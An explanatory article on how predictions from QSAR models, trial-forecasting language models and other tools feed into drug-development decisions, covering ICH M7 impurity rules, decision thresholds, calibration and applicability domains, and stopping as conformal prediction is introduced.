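# Turning AI predictions into decisions in science: uncertainty, expert review and accountability

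## Predictions, judgements and decisions in science

Predictive models in science estimate facts that nobody has measured yet, such as whether a molecule will damage DNA, what shape a protein folds into, or whether a scan shows a tumour. Some consist of rules that experts wrote, while others are statistical or machine-learning systems fitted to past measurements. They are most useful when measurement is slow, expensive or impossible and somebody has to act anyway, as often happens in drug development.

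A prediction is the score, class, range or set of possible answers that a model outputs about an unknown fact. A decision is a choice among actions by someone with the authority to choose. Between the two, somebody has to infer a claim about the world from the model's output. Once somebody has chosen an action, a person or company has to answer for it if it turns out badly. People often leave out these steps, as when they say "the model rejected the compound". Impurities in medicines are a good example because regulators have written down most of the steps.

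### The Ames test and the models that predict it

Every synthetic drug contains traces of other chemicals, such as leftover reagents, by-products of the synthesis and substances formed as the drug breaks down in storage. The most worrying are mutagens, which damage DNA and cause mutations that can start a cancer. Toxicologists generally assume that no dose of a mutagen is safe, so the ordinary limits on impurities are too loose for these chemicals (Honma, 2025, *Guidelines for the assessment and control of mutagenic impurities in pharmaceuticals*).

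The standard way to find a mutagen is the Ames test, which uses bacteria. The laboratory takes strains of *Salmonella* with a genetic defect that stops them making histidine, an amino acid they need, and puts them where histidine is scarce, so few of them multiply. If the chemical causes mutations, some will reverse the defect by chance, and the repaired bacteria grow into visible colonies. *SAR Modeling to Predict Ames Mutagenicity Across Different Salmonella typhimurium Strains* explains that laboratories use several strains with different defects because mutagens differ in the kind of mutation they cause, and that they run the test both with and without rat liver extract because some chemicals become mutagenic only after the body processes them.

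*AmesNet* (Umansky, Woods and colleagues, 2026) reports that a regulatory-grade test covers five strains under both conditions and costs more than $10,000. That excludes the cost of making the chemical. Honma notes that isolating or synthesising enough of an impurity to test is often difficult or impossible.

A quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a biological effect from chemical structure alone. For drug impurities, that effect is the result of an Ames test. Rule-based QSAR models use a library of "structural alerts", pieces of molecules that experts have linked to DNA damage. The commercial system Derek Nexus had 133 alerts for bacterial mutagenicity in the latest version studied in *Management of pharmaceutical ICH M7 (Q)SAR predictions* (Hasselgren, Bercu and colleagues, 2020). Statistical QSAR models instead learn from a training set which fragments are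 associated with positive tests. The training set of one model in the same study held 13,514 chemicals.

The rules for using these models come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and the industry agree on technical requirements. Under ICH's guideline *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), known as M7, a company runs one model of each kind on an impurity without test data. If neither finds an alert, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic without further testing.

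### From a score to a claim

A statistical QSAR model might score a hypothetical impurity at 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software would label it "positive" because the cut-off is 0.5. Both the score and the label are outputs, but the label holds less information, since 0.51 and 0.97 would receive the same one. Another laboratory might divide the scale differently. The scoring rule in *Structural Elucidation of Agrochemical Metabolic Transformation Products Based on Infrared Ion Spectroscopy* averages the results of several tools and treats an average between 0.5 and 0.66, such as 0.62, as positive but with "insufficient reliability".

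The output also depends on the software version. Hasselgren and colleagues ran the same 3,367 chemicals through successive releases of six models, covering four to eight years. Depending on the model, predictions changed from positive to negative for 1.7% to 9.7% of the chemicals, and from negative to positive for 0.5% to 4.8%.

The toxicologist wants a claim about the impurity, and at least two are possible: that it would give a positive Ames test, and that it could cause mutations in patients. The model's developers trained it to predict only the Ames result. Honma points out that a positive Ames test sometimes reflects a mechanism peculiar to bacteria, so animal studies are needed to find out whether the result matters for people. Even a flawless prediction of the Ames result would therefore not establish that the impurity could cause mutations in patients.

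How much to believe the narrower claim depends on the model's record, for which there are a few standard measures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of actual mutagens that the model flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of non-mutagens that it clears.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged chemicals that really are mutagens. Its counterpart, negative predictive value, is the share of cleared chemicals that really are non-mutagens.
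- **Base rate** is how common mutagens are in the population to which people apply the model.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a model is right about chemicals whose true status is known. The toxicologist has only the model's label and needs to know how likely it is to be correct, so predictive value is the more relevant measure. It depends heavily on the base rate. Where mutagens are rare, even a good model's flags can be mostly false alarms, because the model has so many harmless chemicals to misclassify.

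For *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results*, Amberg, Andaya and colleagues (2018) collected QSAR results for 15,886 company chemicals with known Ames outcomes, 17.25% of which were mutagenic. About 60% of the chemicals flagged by both kinds of model were mutagens, compared with about 8% of those cleared by both. Where the models disagreed, the share was in between. A double positive is therefore strong evidence, but it is still wrong about two times in five. If only the statistical model flags the invented impurity, the best guess from these data is that its chance of being mutagenic is somewhere between 8% and 60%, and the toxicologist has no grounds to read the score of 0.62 as a 62% chance.

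She can do better by looking at similar molecules. If a close relative contains the same suspicious fragment and tested negative, the flag is much weaker evidence that her molecule is mutagenic. If a relative tested positive, she checks whether some other part of that molecule explains the result. Amberg and colleagues describe two impurities, cyclohexyldiphenylphosphine and its oxide, that contained a phosphorus group outside the statistical model's training data. Two close relatives, triphenylphosphine and triphenylphosphine oxide, had tested negative, so the reviewers concluded that the impurities were also non-mutagenic. Their conclusion is a judgement whose reasons another toxicologist can dispute, and it is part of the claim rather than the model's output.

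### From the claim to an action, and to someone who answers for it

If the toxicologist decides that the flag on the invented impurity is relevant, ICH lets the company either keep the impurity at or below an acceptable limit or run an Ames test. A negative result overrules the prediction, and the company can treat the impurity as an ordinary one. A positive result makes the impurity a known mutagen, which the company must control or investigate further. The default limit for a drug that people take for more than ten years is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra cancer risk of less than 1 in 100,000 over a lifetime.

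Which option is better depends on factors that no QSAR model takes as inputs, such as the drug's dose and how well the manufacturing process removes the impurity. The limit is 15 parts per million for a drug with a daily dose of 100 milligrams, and 1.5 parts per million for a daily dose of one gram. A company whose process already brings the impurity below the limit may as well accept it without finding out whether the chemical is a mutagen. Another company may hold the same belief about the impurity but be unable to meet the limit, which gives it a strong reason to pay for the test.

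The same alert can also require no action. ICH does not require companies to follow up on an alert alone in Phase 1 trials, the first studies of a drug in people, if dosing lasts no more than 14 days, or for products already on the market. Both exemptions exclude a few chemical families of exceptionally potent carcinogens, including the N-nitroso compounds. A short trial reduces how much of the impurity people take, but not how likely it is to be a mutagen. The UK Committee on Mutagenicity's *COM guidance statement (G11)* (2026) says more generally that a QSAR prediction needs to be fit for the regulatory purpose, and that this is a separate condition from having a scientifically valid model.

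The rule for double negatives is also a decision. In the data from Amberg and colleagues, roughly one in twelve chemicals that both models predicted to be non-mutagenic was a mutagen, yet two negative predictions are enough for a company to stop testing. People chose to accept that risk, and the choice may well be sensible, given how many impurities a single drug can have and how hard some are to test.

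Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. For impurities, this duty falls on the applicant, the company seeking permission for a trial or a sale. Hasselgren and colleagues report that larger companies usually do the assessment in-house and smaller ones hire consultants, but the applicant is responsible either way. Explaining a decision only by saying "the model gave 0.62" would be inadequate because it would leave out why the toxicologist believed the flag and why the company chose a limit over a test.

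### Where predictions enter drug development

Predictions inform many decisions about a drug besides those about impurities. The table lists the main ones, from the first choice of molecules to the release of a finished batch.

| Decision | What a prediction contributes | Cost of an error | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing compounds | A ranking of candidate molecules, often before anyone has made them | Small per compound: a wasted synthesis, or a good molecule lost | Later tests can catch a bad compound. A good one that the team dropped rarely gets a second look |
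| Preclinical safety | Likely hazards, and which tests to run first | Large: years of work and millions of dollars if a hazard surfaces late | The money and time are gone, but no patient has taken the drug |
| Starting the next trial | Expected benefit, side effects and suitable dose | Very large: harm to participants, the cost of the trial, or the loss of a useful drug | The company can stop a trial, but it cannot undo the exposure |
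| Regulatory submission | Evidence in place of some experiments, as with QSAR results for impurities | Delay or refusal, or approval of a product with a hidden flaw | New data can repair a weak submission, slowly. A flawed approval affects patients until someone notices |
| Manufacturing release | An estimate that a batch meets its quality limits | A wasted batch or a shortage, or a defective medicine in use | The company can retest a batch it still holds. A recall retrieves only what patients have not taken |

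Costs and irreversibility generally increase down the table, though not evenly. Umansky and colleagues estimate that preparing a candidate for human trials takes about three years and can cost more than $10 million. A failed Ames test near the end can put all of that at risk. They work for a company that develops prediction software, so they benefit if late failures look expensive, but there is little doubt that later failures cost more. That is the reason to screen early with a cheap and imperfect model.

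Early errors are harder to detect when a model wrongly rejects a molecule than when it wrongly passes one. A later Ames test will probably expose a mutagen that the model passed, but if the model rejects a harmless molecule, the team drops it and never runs the test that would have shown the mistake. A company can therefore spend years using a model that rejects too many harmless molecules and see little evidence of the problem.

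A QSAR prediction made early in drug development may no longer match what the current software gives when the company applies to sell the drug. Hasselgren and colleagues put the gap between the first application to test a drug in people and the first application to sell it at six to seven years, and vendors typically update their software every year during that time. They report ICH's advice that companies need not rerun predictions throughout development but should do so when preparing to market the drug.

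In drug manufacturing, a prediction can replace a measurement. ICH permits a company to leave an impurity off every specification, with no routine test for it, if the company understands its process well enough to be confident that the level will stay below the limit. The supporting evidence may include an estimated "purge factor", a prediction of how thoroughly the later steps of the synthesis remove the impurity. No routine test would reveal an error in that estimate.

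### A more accurate model can be the worse one to act on

In *Progress in Predicting Ames Test Outcomes from Chemical Structures*, Uesawa (2024) re-evaluated the entries in two international competitions to predict Ames results. In the earlier competition, 14.5% of the 12,140 test chemicals were mutagens. A model that called every chemical non-mutagenic would have been right 85.5% of the time while finding no mutagens.

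In a set of 1,000 chemicals that includes 145 mutagens, a model that flags nothing is right 85.5% of the time. A second, hypothetical model that catches 120 of the mutagens and wrongly flags 150 of the other 855 chemicals is right 82.5% of the time. Testing all 270 chemicals it flags, at $10,000 each, would cost $2.7 million. A team screening early compounds, most of which it will drop anyway, might refuse to pay that. For impurities in a pill that people will take for decades, letting all 145 mutagens through would be indefensible. The accuracy figures are the same in both situations, so they do not help to choose between the models.

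Published figures need the same care. Honma writes that QSAR tools had sensitivities below 50% for novel chemicals when M7 appeared in 2014, and that the average accuracy of many tools has since reached about 85%. Sensitivity and accuracy are different measures, and if "accuracy" has its usual meaning, 85% is roughly what the do-nothing model scores on the competition chemicals. High sensitivity alone can also mislead. Umansky and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 0.87 for DeepAmes, a model from a US Food and Drug Administration programme, but a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.52. That implies a specificity of about 0.17, so the model would also flag roughly five out of every six harmless chemicals.

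If a model improved on every one of these measures, the company would still have a choice to make. Even for a proven mutagen, ICH allows case-by-case exceptions to the usual limit when the disease is severe or patients have few other treatments.

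## When a probability is enough to act on

A company that knows the probability of a hazard still has to decide whether that probability is high enough to act on. The standard method is to compare expected losses. The expected loss of an action is the sum of the losses from each possible outcome, each multiplied by that outcome's probability.

Suppose an impurity has a probability p of being a mutagen, and the company can either control it to the strict limit for mutagens or accept it as an ordinary impurity. Controlling it is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the cost of a false positive. Accepting it is a mistake only if it is a mutagen, so the expected loss is p × C_FN, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative. The two losses are equal when p has the value

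p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Above this value, the decision threshold, controlling the impurity has the lower expected loss. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020), following the computer scientist Charles Elkan's account of the rule, notes that a cut-off of 0.5 corresponds to equal losses from the two mistakes. In drug safety, these losses are rarely equal.

The loss from each error is the extra harm compared with making the right decision, as the derivation in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows. For example, controlling a real mutagen costs money, so the company subtracts that cost from the loss caused by missing one. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as harmful as an unnecessary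 procedure. The threshold is then 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

*To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the formula also requires p to be a calibrated probability, meaning one that matches how often the event happens, rather than a score that only ranks cases.

### One model, two base rates

Suppose a company runs a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% on 1,000 impurities. Needlessly controlling a harmless impurity is a loss of 1 unit and accepting a mutagen is a loss of 19, so the threshold for controlling an impurity is a 1/20, or 5%, probability that it is mutagenic. The table gives the results for two base rates.

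| | 10% are mutagens | 30% are mutagens |
|---|---|---|
| Mutagens flagged / cleared | 80 / 20 | 240 / 60 |
| Harmless impurities flagged / cleared | 135 / 765 | 105 / 595 |
| Chance that a cleared impurity is a mutagen | 20 in 785, or 2.5% | 60 in 655, or 9.2% |
| Chance that a flagged impurity is a mutagen | 37% | 70% |
| Total loss if the company follows the model | 515 | 1,245 |
| Total loss if it controls everything | 900 | 700 |
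| Total loss if it accepts everything | 1,900 | 5,700 |

At the 10% base rate, a negative prediction leaves a risk of 2.5%, which is below the threshold, so the company can accept the impurity. At a 30% base rate, a negative prediction from the same model leaves a risk of 9.2%, which is too high to accept. Above a base rate of about 18%, the company does better to ignore the model's negative predictions and control every impurity.

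This matters in practice because real base rates can be close to 18%. Of the company chemicals that Amberg and colleagues collected, 17.25% were mutagens. The example is also optimistic in assuming that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, since a different set of impurities often involves unfamiliar chemistry, on which a model may make more mistakes.

### What another test is worth

At the 30% base rate, an impurity that the model has cleared still has a 9.2% chance of being a mutagen. Accepting it has an expected loss of 0.092 × 19, or about 1.74 units. Controlling it has an expected loss of about 0.91 units, so the company should control it if it has to act now. A perfect assay would remove this loss, because the company would then control only the real mutagens. If the assay costs more than about 0.91 units, the company would do better to control the impurity without testing.

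A unit is the cost of needlessly controlling one impurity. If that cost is $50,000 of extra purification, a perfect assay is worth up to about $45,000, and an Ames test at a little over $10,000 looks like good value, provided the company can get enough of the chemical to test. If control costs only $8,000, the test costs more than it could save.

An imperfect assay that correctly identifies 90% of mutagens and 90% of harmless impurities would be worth less, about 0.64 units in the same situation. An assay is worth nothing if none of its possible results would change what the company does. If an impurity has a 2.5% probability of being a mutagen, the odds must roughly double to cross the 5% threshold, so a weak extra check that cannot raise them that much has no value for this decision, however cheap it is. Perfect information is worth most, 0.95 units, when the probability is exactly at the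 threshold and the two actions are equally good.

### Declining to classify

A company can build testing into the rule from the start, as a third option besides controlling and accepting. Engineers call the result Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Declining to classify has a fixed loss, such as the price of a test or an hour of an expert's time, and the user takes whichever of the three options has the lowest expected loss. In the simplest version, where any error has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of d, the machine should decline whenever its most probable answer has a probability below 1 − d.

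A classifier that always has to answer has only one threshold to set, as *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem* (2013) notes, while one that can decline to answer has two. Suppose a conclusive test costs half a unit in the impurity example. Accepting is then best when the risk is below 0.5/19, or 2.6%, testing is best between 2.6% and 50%, and controlling is best above 50%. Of the four groups in the table, the company would accept the impurities at 2.5%, test those at 9.2% and 37%, and control those at 70% without testing them. If the test costs more than 0.95 units, testing is never the best choice.

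Software that returns an "indeterminate" result for middling scores follows the same rule only if its developers know what probabilities those scores correspond to and considered the burden of a follow-up when they chose the limits.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers face the same comparison between following a model, treating everyone and treating no one. Many of them use decision curve analysis, which Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, set out for readers who find it confusing. It replaces the total loss with a figure called net benefit:

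net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

Here n is the number of people and p_t is the threshold probability. The last term is an exchange rate between false positives and true positives. Vickers and colleagues compare it to the exchange rate a wine importer uses to subtract costs in euros from income in dollars. At a threshold of 5%, the rate is 1/19, so 19 false positives cancel out one true positive.

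In the impurity example with a 10% base rate, the model has a net benefit of 0.073, compared with 0.053 for controlling every impurity. A net benefit of 0.073 is equivalent to finding 7.3 mutagens per 100 impurities with no false alarms. At the 30% base rate, the model has a net benefit of 0.234, compared with 0.263 for controlling every impurity, so controlling every impurity is better, which matches the comparison of losses in the table.

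Doctors and patients have different thresholds, so a decision curve plots net benefit across a range of them. In the hypothetical study that Vickers and colleagues use, 10% of men with a raised result on a prostate blood test have high-grade cancer. A doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, and is in effect treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. One test in the study has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. At the 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.03, compared with zero for biopsying everyone, so using the test is better. At a threshold of 5%, which would suit a more worried patient, the test's net benefit is about 0.035 and that of biopsying everyone is 0.053, so biopsying everyone is better.

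Vickers and colleagues warn against using a decision curve to choose the best threshold. Researchers should first decide which thresholds are reasonable, based on the harms involved, and then check whether the model does better than the alternatives across that range. If the reasonable range is 5% to 20%, a model that helps only above 30% is not useful for that decision.

Their method can also include the burden of the model or test, which matters if using it requires an invasive procedure. The investigators ask how many patients they would put through a perfect version of the test to find one case. If the answer is 50, they subtract 1/50, or 0.02, from the net benefit. That would remove most of the 0.03 in the prostate example.

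### Costs that nobody can measure

One objection is that nobody can say how many needless purifications equal one cancer. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning during breast irradiation* says that the profit from a correct decision and the loss from a wrong one are unknown in most applications, and impossible to measure.

*Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* points out that a threshold implicitly encodes the ratio of the harms from the two kinds of error, whether or not anyone meant it to. For example, ICH's rule for double negatives leaves a risk of about 8% in the data from Amberg and colleagues. For someone weighing only the two errors, accepting that risk makes sense if a missed mutagen is less than about 11.5 times as bad as a needless intervention. Perhaps nobody had such a ratio in mind,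 and the figure is rough because the impurities in real drugs may have a different base rate. But the rule implies a ratio even if nobody names one, and abandoning the model would not avoid the judgment, because controlling everything or accepting everything also implies a view about the two harms.

The ratio does not have to be exact either. In the impurity example, accepting an impurity at 2.5% is right as long as a missed mutagen is less than about 38 times as bad as needless control. Controlling one at 9.2% is right if a miss is more than about 10 times as bad. People who put the ratio between 10 and 38 would therefore make the same two decisions, so they don't need to agree on whether it is 19. Researchers can also report results for a range of ratios. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* sets its range of interest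 at thresholds from 5% to 30%, which covers everyone who thinks a missed cancer is between 2.33 and 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral for further checks.

Sometimes much of the ratio comes from evidence. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, the drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%. The only value judgement is that a heart attack and a stroke are equally bad, and a doctor can ask a patient directly whether they agree.

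The reply seems right to me, but it shows only that a ratio exists, not that the ratio is fair.

 The company pays for a needless purification, while patients bear the harm of a missed mutagen, and a single number can hide that difference.

### Why the best-looking candidate disappoints

When a screening team scores many candidates and takes forward the best, the top score usually overstates how good that candidate is, so comparing it with a threshold can mislead the team. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning neither too high nor too low on average. The top candidate usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its error happened to be favourable.

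*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof that when a team chooses the candidate with the highest unbiased estimate, that candidate's true value is on average no higher than its estimate. The chosen candidate's true value cannot be higher than the truly best candidate's, and its estimate cannot be lower than the best candidate's estimate, or the team would have chosen differently. So the chosen candidate's true value minus its estimate is never more than the same difference for the best candidate. Because the estimates are unbiased, that difference averages zero for the best candidate, so it must average zero or less for the chosen one. The average is below zero whenever the team has some chance of choosing wrongly.

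If three candidates are all truly worth zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's estimate averages 0.85. The disappointment, which is the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value, shrinks if one candidate is clearly better than the rest. With true values one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, even though the team picks the best candidate 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler first reported 0.22, then corrected an error in their simulation in 2007. The bias is worst when there are many close competitors, as *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) notes, and most early drug screens have many.

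Smith and Winkler propose correcting for this overestimation by pulling each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the expected true value of a candidate is the average of all candidates plus a fraction of its estimated lead over that average. The fraction is τ²/(τ² + s²), where τ² is the variance of the true values and s² is the variance of the error. *SAGE* (2026) applies this formula to a different search, for better prompts for language models, and calls its own headline gain of 29.4% too optimistic for the same reason.

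Suppose a team screens 1,000 molecules whose true values average zero, and the errors in the estimates have the same variance as the true values. The top molecule's expected true value is then half its estimate. In units of the standard deviation of the true values, its estimate will be about 4.6 and its true value about 2.3 on average. That is still far better than a molecule picked at random, so the team should go ahead with it, but should plan on a value of about 2.3 rather than 4.6.

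When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change which molecule ranks first. If one molecule has an estimate of 4 and an error variance three times the variance of the true values, its estimate shrinks to 1. If another has an estimate of 2.5 and an error variance a quarter of the variance of the true values, its estimate shrinks only to 2, which makes it the better choice.

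The correction depends on knowing how much the candidates really vary, and a team that overestimates this variation will correct too little. It is safer to measure the winner again, independently, and estimate its value from the new measurement alone, because the error in that measurement did not affect the selection. This costs money, however. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares correction methods for randomised experiments and finds that the best one depends on the decision-maker's goal and the likely size of the effects.

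Docking, in which software scores how well molecules would fit into a protein, involves extreme selection. Researchers have typically looked only at the top 0.01% or 0.001% of molecules, or even fewer, according to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*. Larger searches can find better molecules, though their scores can still exaggerate how good those molecules are. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compared a search of 2.6 billion molecules with one of 7 million. The larger search found more potent molecules and had higher hit rates among the best scores, but the researchers had tested only 34 molecules from the smaller one.

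### The chance that a trial succeeds

The same optimism can affect the decision to start a clinical trial. Companies usually choose the number of patients that gives the trial a certain power, often 80% or 90%. Power is the probability of a statistically significant result if the drug's true effect has a particular size. Nobody knows the true effect before the trial, so 90% power does not mean a 90% chance of success, though people easily read it that way.

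O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell (2005), in *Assurance in clinical trial design*, recommend a different figure called assurance, which is the trial's power averaged over all the effects the drug might have, with more weight on the more plausible ones. The weights form a prior distribution, which can come from earlier trials or expert judgement.

For example, a company might expect a drug to lower blood pressure by 10 points and plan a trial with 90% power to detect that effect. If the true effect is 5 points, the power is only about 37%. If it is 15 points, the power is nearly 100%. Power falls by 53 percentage points in the first case and rises by less than 10 in the second, so uncertainty about the effect lowers the average power. If the company's uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on 10 points with a standard deviation of 5, this average, called the assurance, is about 75%.

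A larger trial helps less than the power calculation suggests. Doubling the number of patients raises the power from 90% to 99.6%, but the assurance only from 75% to about 85%. *Assurance calculations for planning clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Ren and Oakley, 2013) explains that assurance has a ceiling, which is the prior probability that the drug works well enough. If the company also thought there was a 40% chance that the drug had no effect, the assurance of the original trial would be about 46%, and adding patients could not raise it much above 60%.

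The expected effect of 10 points may be too high. If the company chose this drug because it had the best early results of several, those results probably overestimate its effect. If the company lowers its estimate to 7 points and leaves the rest of the original example unchanged, the assurance falls from 75% to about 56%.

Statisticians disagree about what should count as success. Assurance, as O'Hagan and colleagues define it, includes significant results for drugs that do nothing, which contribute about one percentage point of the 46% above. *A Review of Bayesian Perspectives on Sample Size Derivation for Confirmatory Trials* describes stricter definitions that count a significant result only if the drug's effect is also real, or large enough to matter to patients. The difference is small here, but a company comparing two projects should use the same definition for both.

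Companies use assurance to decide what to fund. Crisp, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *Practical experiences of adopting assurance as a quantitative framework*, describe how it helps win approval from the boards that fund trials. *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* applies it to a proposed trial of a skin treatment for premature babies in Kenya.

### AI forecasts of trial results

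An AI system could in principle supply the probability of success directly. Testing such systems is difficult because many trial results appear in press releases, conference posters or company accounts long before they reach an official registry, so a model may remember an outcome that it appears to predict. In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a test that tries to prevent this. They used automated web searches to remove any trial with results public before a cut-off date, then checked 50 of the remaining trials by hand. They found earlier results for only one, in a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn, and dropped that trial.

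Their more recent set has 857 questions about 240 trials, with a cut-off at the end of August 2025. No method was best on every type of question. One group of questions asked whether patients on the treatment would do significantly better than those in the comparison group. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two large language models from 2025, each had a balanced accuracy of about 74% on these, where guessing would give 50%. A small neural network trained on past trials scored 68%. Both language models scored about 58% on whether a trial would meet its endpoint, the result it set out in advance to achieve, while the small network again scored 68%.

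Some of the study's more striking results call for caution. OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 60% to 93% on one type of question when it could search the web, but there were only about 50 questions of that type, and the gain on the earlier set was four points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on endpoint questions in the earlier set and 58% in the later one. The earlier set includes trials whose results came out before the model's training data ended, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it may have remembered some answers. That is plausible, but GPT-5, which they do not flag for this problem, fell almost as far, from 78% to 58%, so the later questions were probably harder too.

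*DeepImagine* (2026) describes training a model to work out how a past trial's result would have changed if one feature, such as the dose group or the number of patients, had been different. The paper reports that this substantially outperforms training a model to predict outcomes directly.

Whether a model with 74% accuracy is useful depends on how likely success must be for a trial to be worth running. Suppose half the trials of a certain kind succeed, and a model correctly predicts 74% of the successes and 74% of the failures. A favourable forecast then means a 74% chance of success, and an unfavourable one means a 26% chance. If a trial costs $100 million and success would bring in $300 million, the company breaks even on average when the chance of success is one third, so an unfavourable forecast is a reason to cancel. If success would bring in $500 million, the break-even chance falls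 to 20%, and the company should run the trial whatever the forecast.

This calculation had to assume the probabilities, because Wang and colleagues asked the language models only for the most likely answer, not its probability. Safety forecasts raise a similar difficulty. *A novel language model for predicting serious adverse event results* (2025) describes a model that uses only the information researchers register before a trial starts. Given one trial in which the treatment group had the higher rate of serious adverse events and one in which it did not, the model ranks the two correctly about 78% of the time. Its predictions of the actual rate in the comparison group are typically off by about 19 percentage points, so if it forecasts 20%, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about zero to 40%. Good ranking may be enough to choose which trials to watch most closely, but it cannot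 show that a particular trial has crossed a threshold, because dividing every predicted probability by ten would leave the ranking unchanged.

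## Whether a model's stated uncertainty can be trusted

The decision threshold is useful only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. Most models output a probability or a confidence score, but users can learn how reliable that number is only by checking it against cases with known answers.

### Noise and limited knowledge

Two laboratories that measure the same compound often get slightly different results, so even a perfect model could not predict the next measurement exactly. Statisticians call the uncertainty from this variation aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, for example when a model's training set held few molecules like the one in question. More training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but reducing assay noise requires improving the assay or averaging repeated runs.

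A team's next step should depend on the source of the uncertainty. If predictions for a new family of molecules are uncertain because the training set contained none of them, testing a few members may reduce the uncertainty for the whole family. If the uncertainty comes mostly from assay noise, spending money on more training data will do little to reduce it.

*Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (Badkul and Xie, 2025) describes a model that predicts how strongly a molecule binds to a protein by combining several smaller networks, known as experts. Badkul and Xie try to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. They treat disagreement among the experts as epistemic uncertainty, and the spread that each expert predicts around its own answer as aleatoric uncertainty. They are cautious about this split because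 nobody can observe the true split to check it against.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To test this, researchers take predictions for cases with known outcomes, group them by predicted probability, and plot how often the event happened in each group. This plot is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated model's points lie on its diagonal. If a model gives a group of chemicals an 80% probability of being mutagens but only 60% of them are, the point for that group lies below the diagonal and the model is overconfident there. The expected calibration error is the average distance of the points from the diagonal, with more weight on larger groups.

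The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Unlike the reliability diagram, it also reflects how well a model tells cases apart. In the earlier example of 1,000 impurities with a 10% base rate, a model that gives every impurity a probability of 10% is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them, and its Brier score is 0.090. A model that gives 37% to the flagged impurities and 2.5% to the cleared ones is equally well calibrated and scores 0.070.

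Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, compared four standard classifiers that predict whether a compound crosses the blood-brain barrier. The classifiers' expected calibration errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.10, and their Brier scores from 0.085 to 0.117. These are respectable models, since predicting the base rate for every compound would give a Brier score of 0.18.

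A model can be well calibrated overall and still be seriously wrong about a subgroup. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 impurities a 20% probability of being a mutagen, and 200 of them are. Its calibration looks perfect on a reliability diagram. But 800 of the impurities come from familiar chemistry and include 100 mutagens, or 12.5%, while the other 200 come from a new type of synthesis and also include 100 mutagens, or 50%. A company that accepts impurities with a predicted probability below 30% would accept all 1,000, including the 200 with a true risk of 50%. To find the problem, someone has to think of checking the new chemistry separately and have enough test results to do so.

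### The applicability domain

A model's applicability domain is the range of inputs for which its training and testing give reason to rely on it. The domain has no natural boundary, so developers estimate it indirectly. Many measure how close a new molecule is to the training compounds. Software lists the small fragments in each of two molecules and calculates their Tanimoto similarity, which is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that appear in either. If two molecules contain 50 different fragments between them and share 30, their similarity is 0.6. A developer might place a molecule outside the domain if its similarity to every training compound is below a chosen cut-off.

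Other software checks fragment coverage, or whether every part of the molecule appears in the training set. The phosphorus compounds that Amberg and colleagues described failed this kind of check, which left the question to expert reviewers. Developers can also train several models on similar data and see where their predictions disagree, which tends to happen where the data are sparse.

None of these methods measures the error itself. Badkul and Xie turned the disagreement among their experts directly into ranges meant to contain the true binding strength 90% of the time, but they did so only 48% of the time. Disagreement showed fairly well which predictions were worse, but not how wrong they were.

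A model can also be confidently wrong about ordinary molecules. Among compounds that do not cross into the brain, Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov found 13 whose ring skeleton was a plain benzene ring, and the model was confidently wrong about nine of them. It made no such errors on complex skeletons of several fused rings. Benzene rings are common both in compounds that cross into the brain and in those that do not, so they do little to distinguish the two, and the model defaulted to the more common answer. The sample is small and comes from a single split of the data, but a check on distance or fragments would probably have passed all of these molecules.

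### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. Chemists first adopted it largely as an alternative way to handle the applicability domain. For the Ames test, with 99 calibration cases and a 10% error rate, the usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows.

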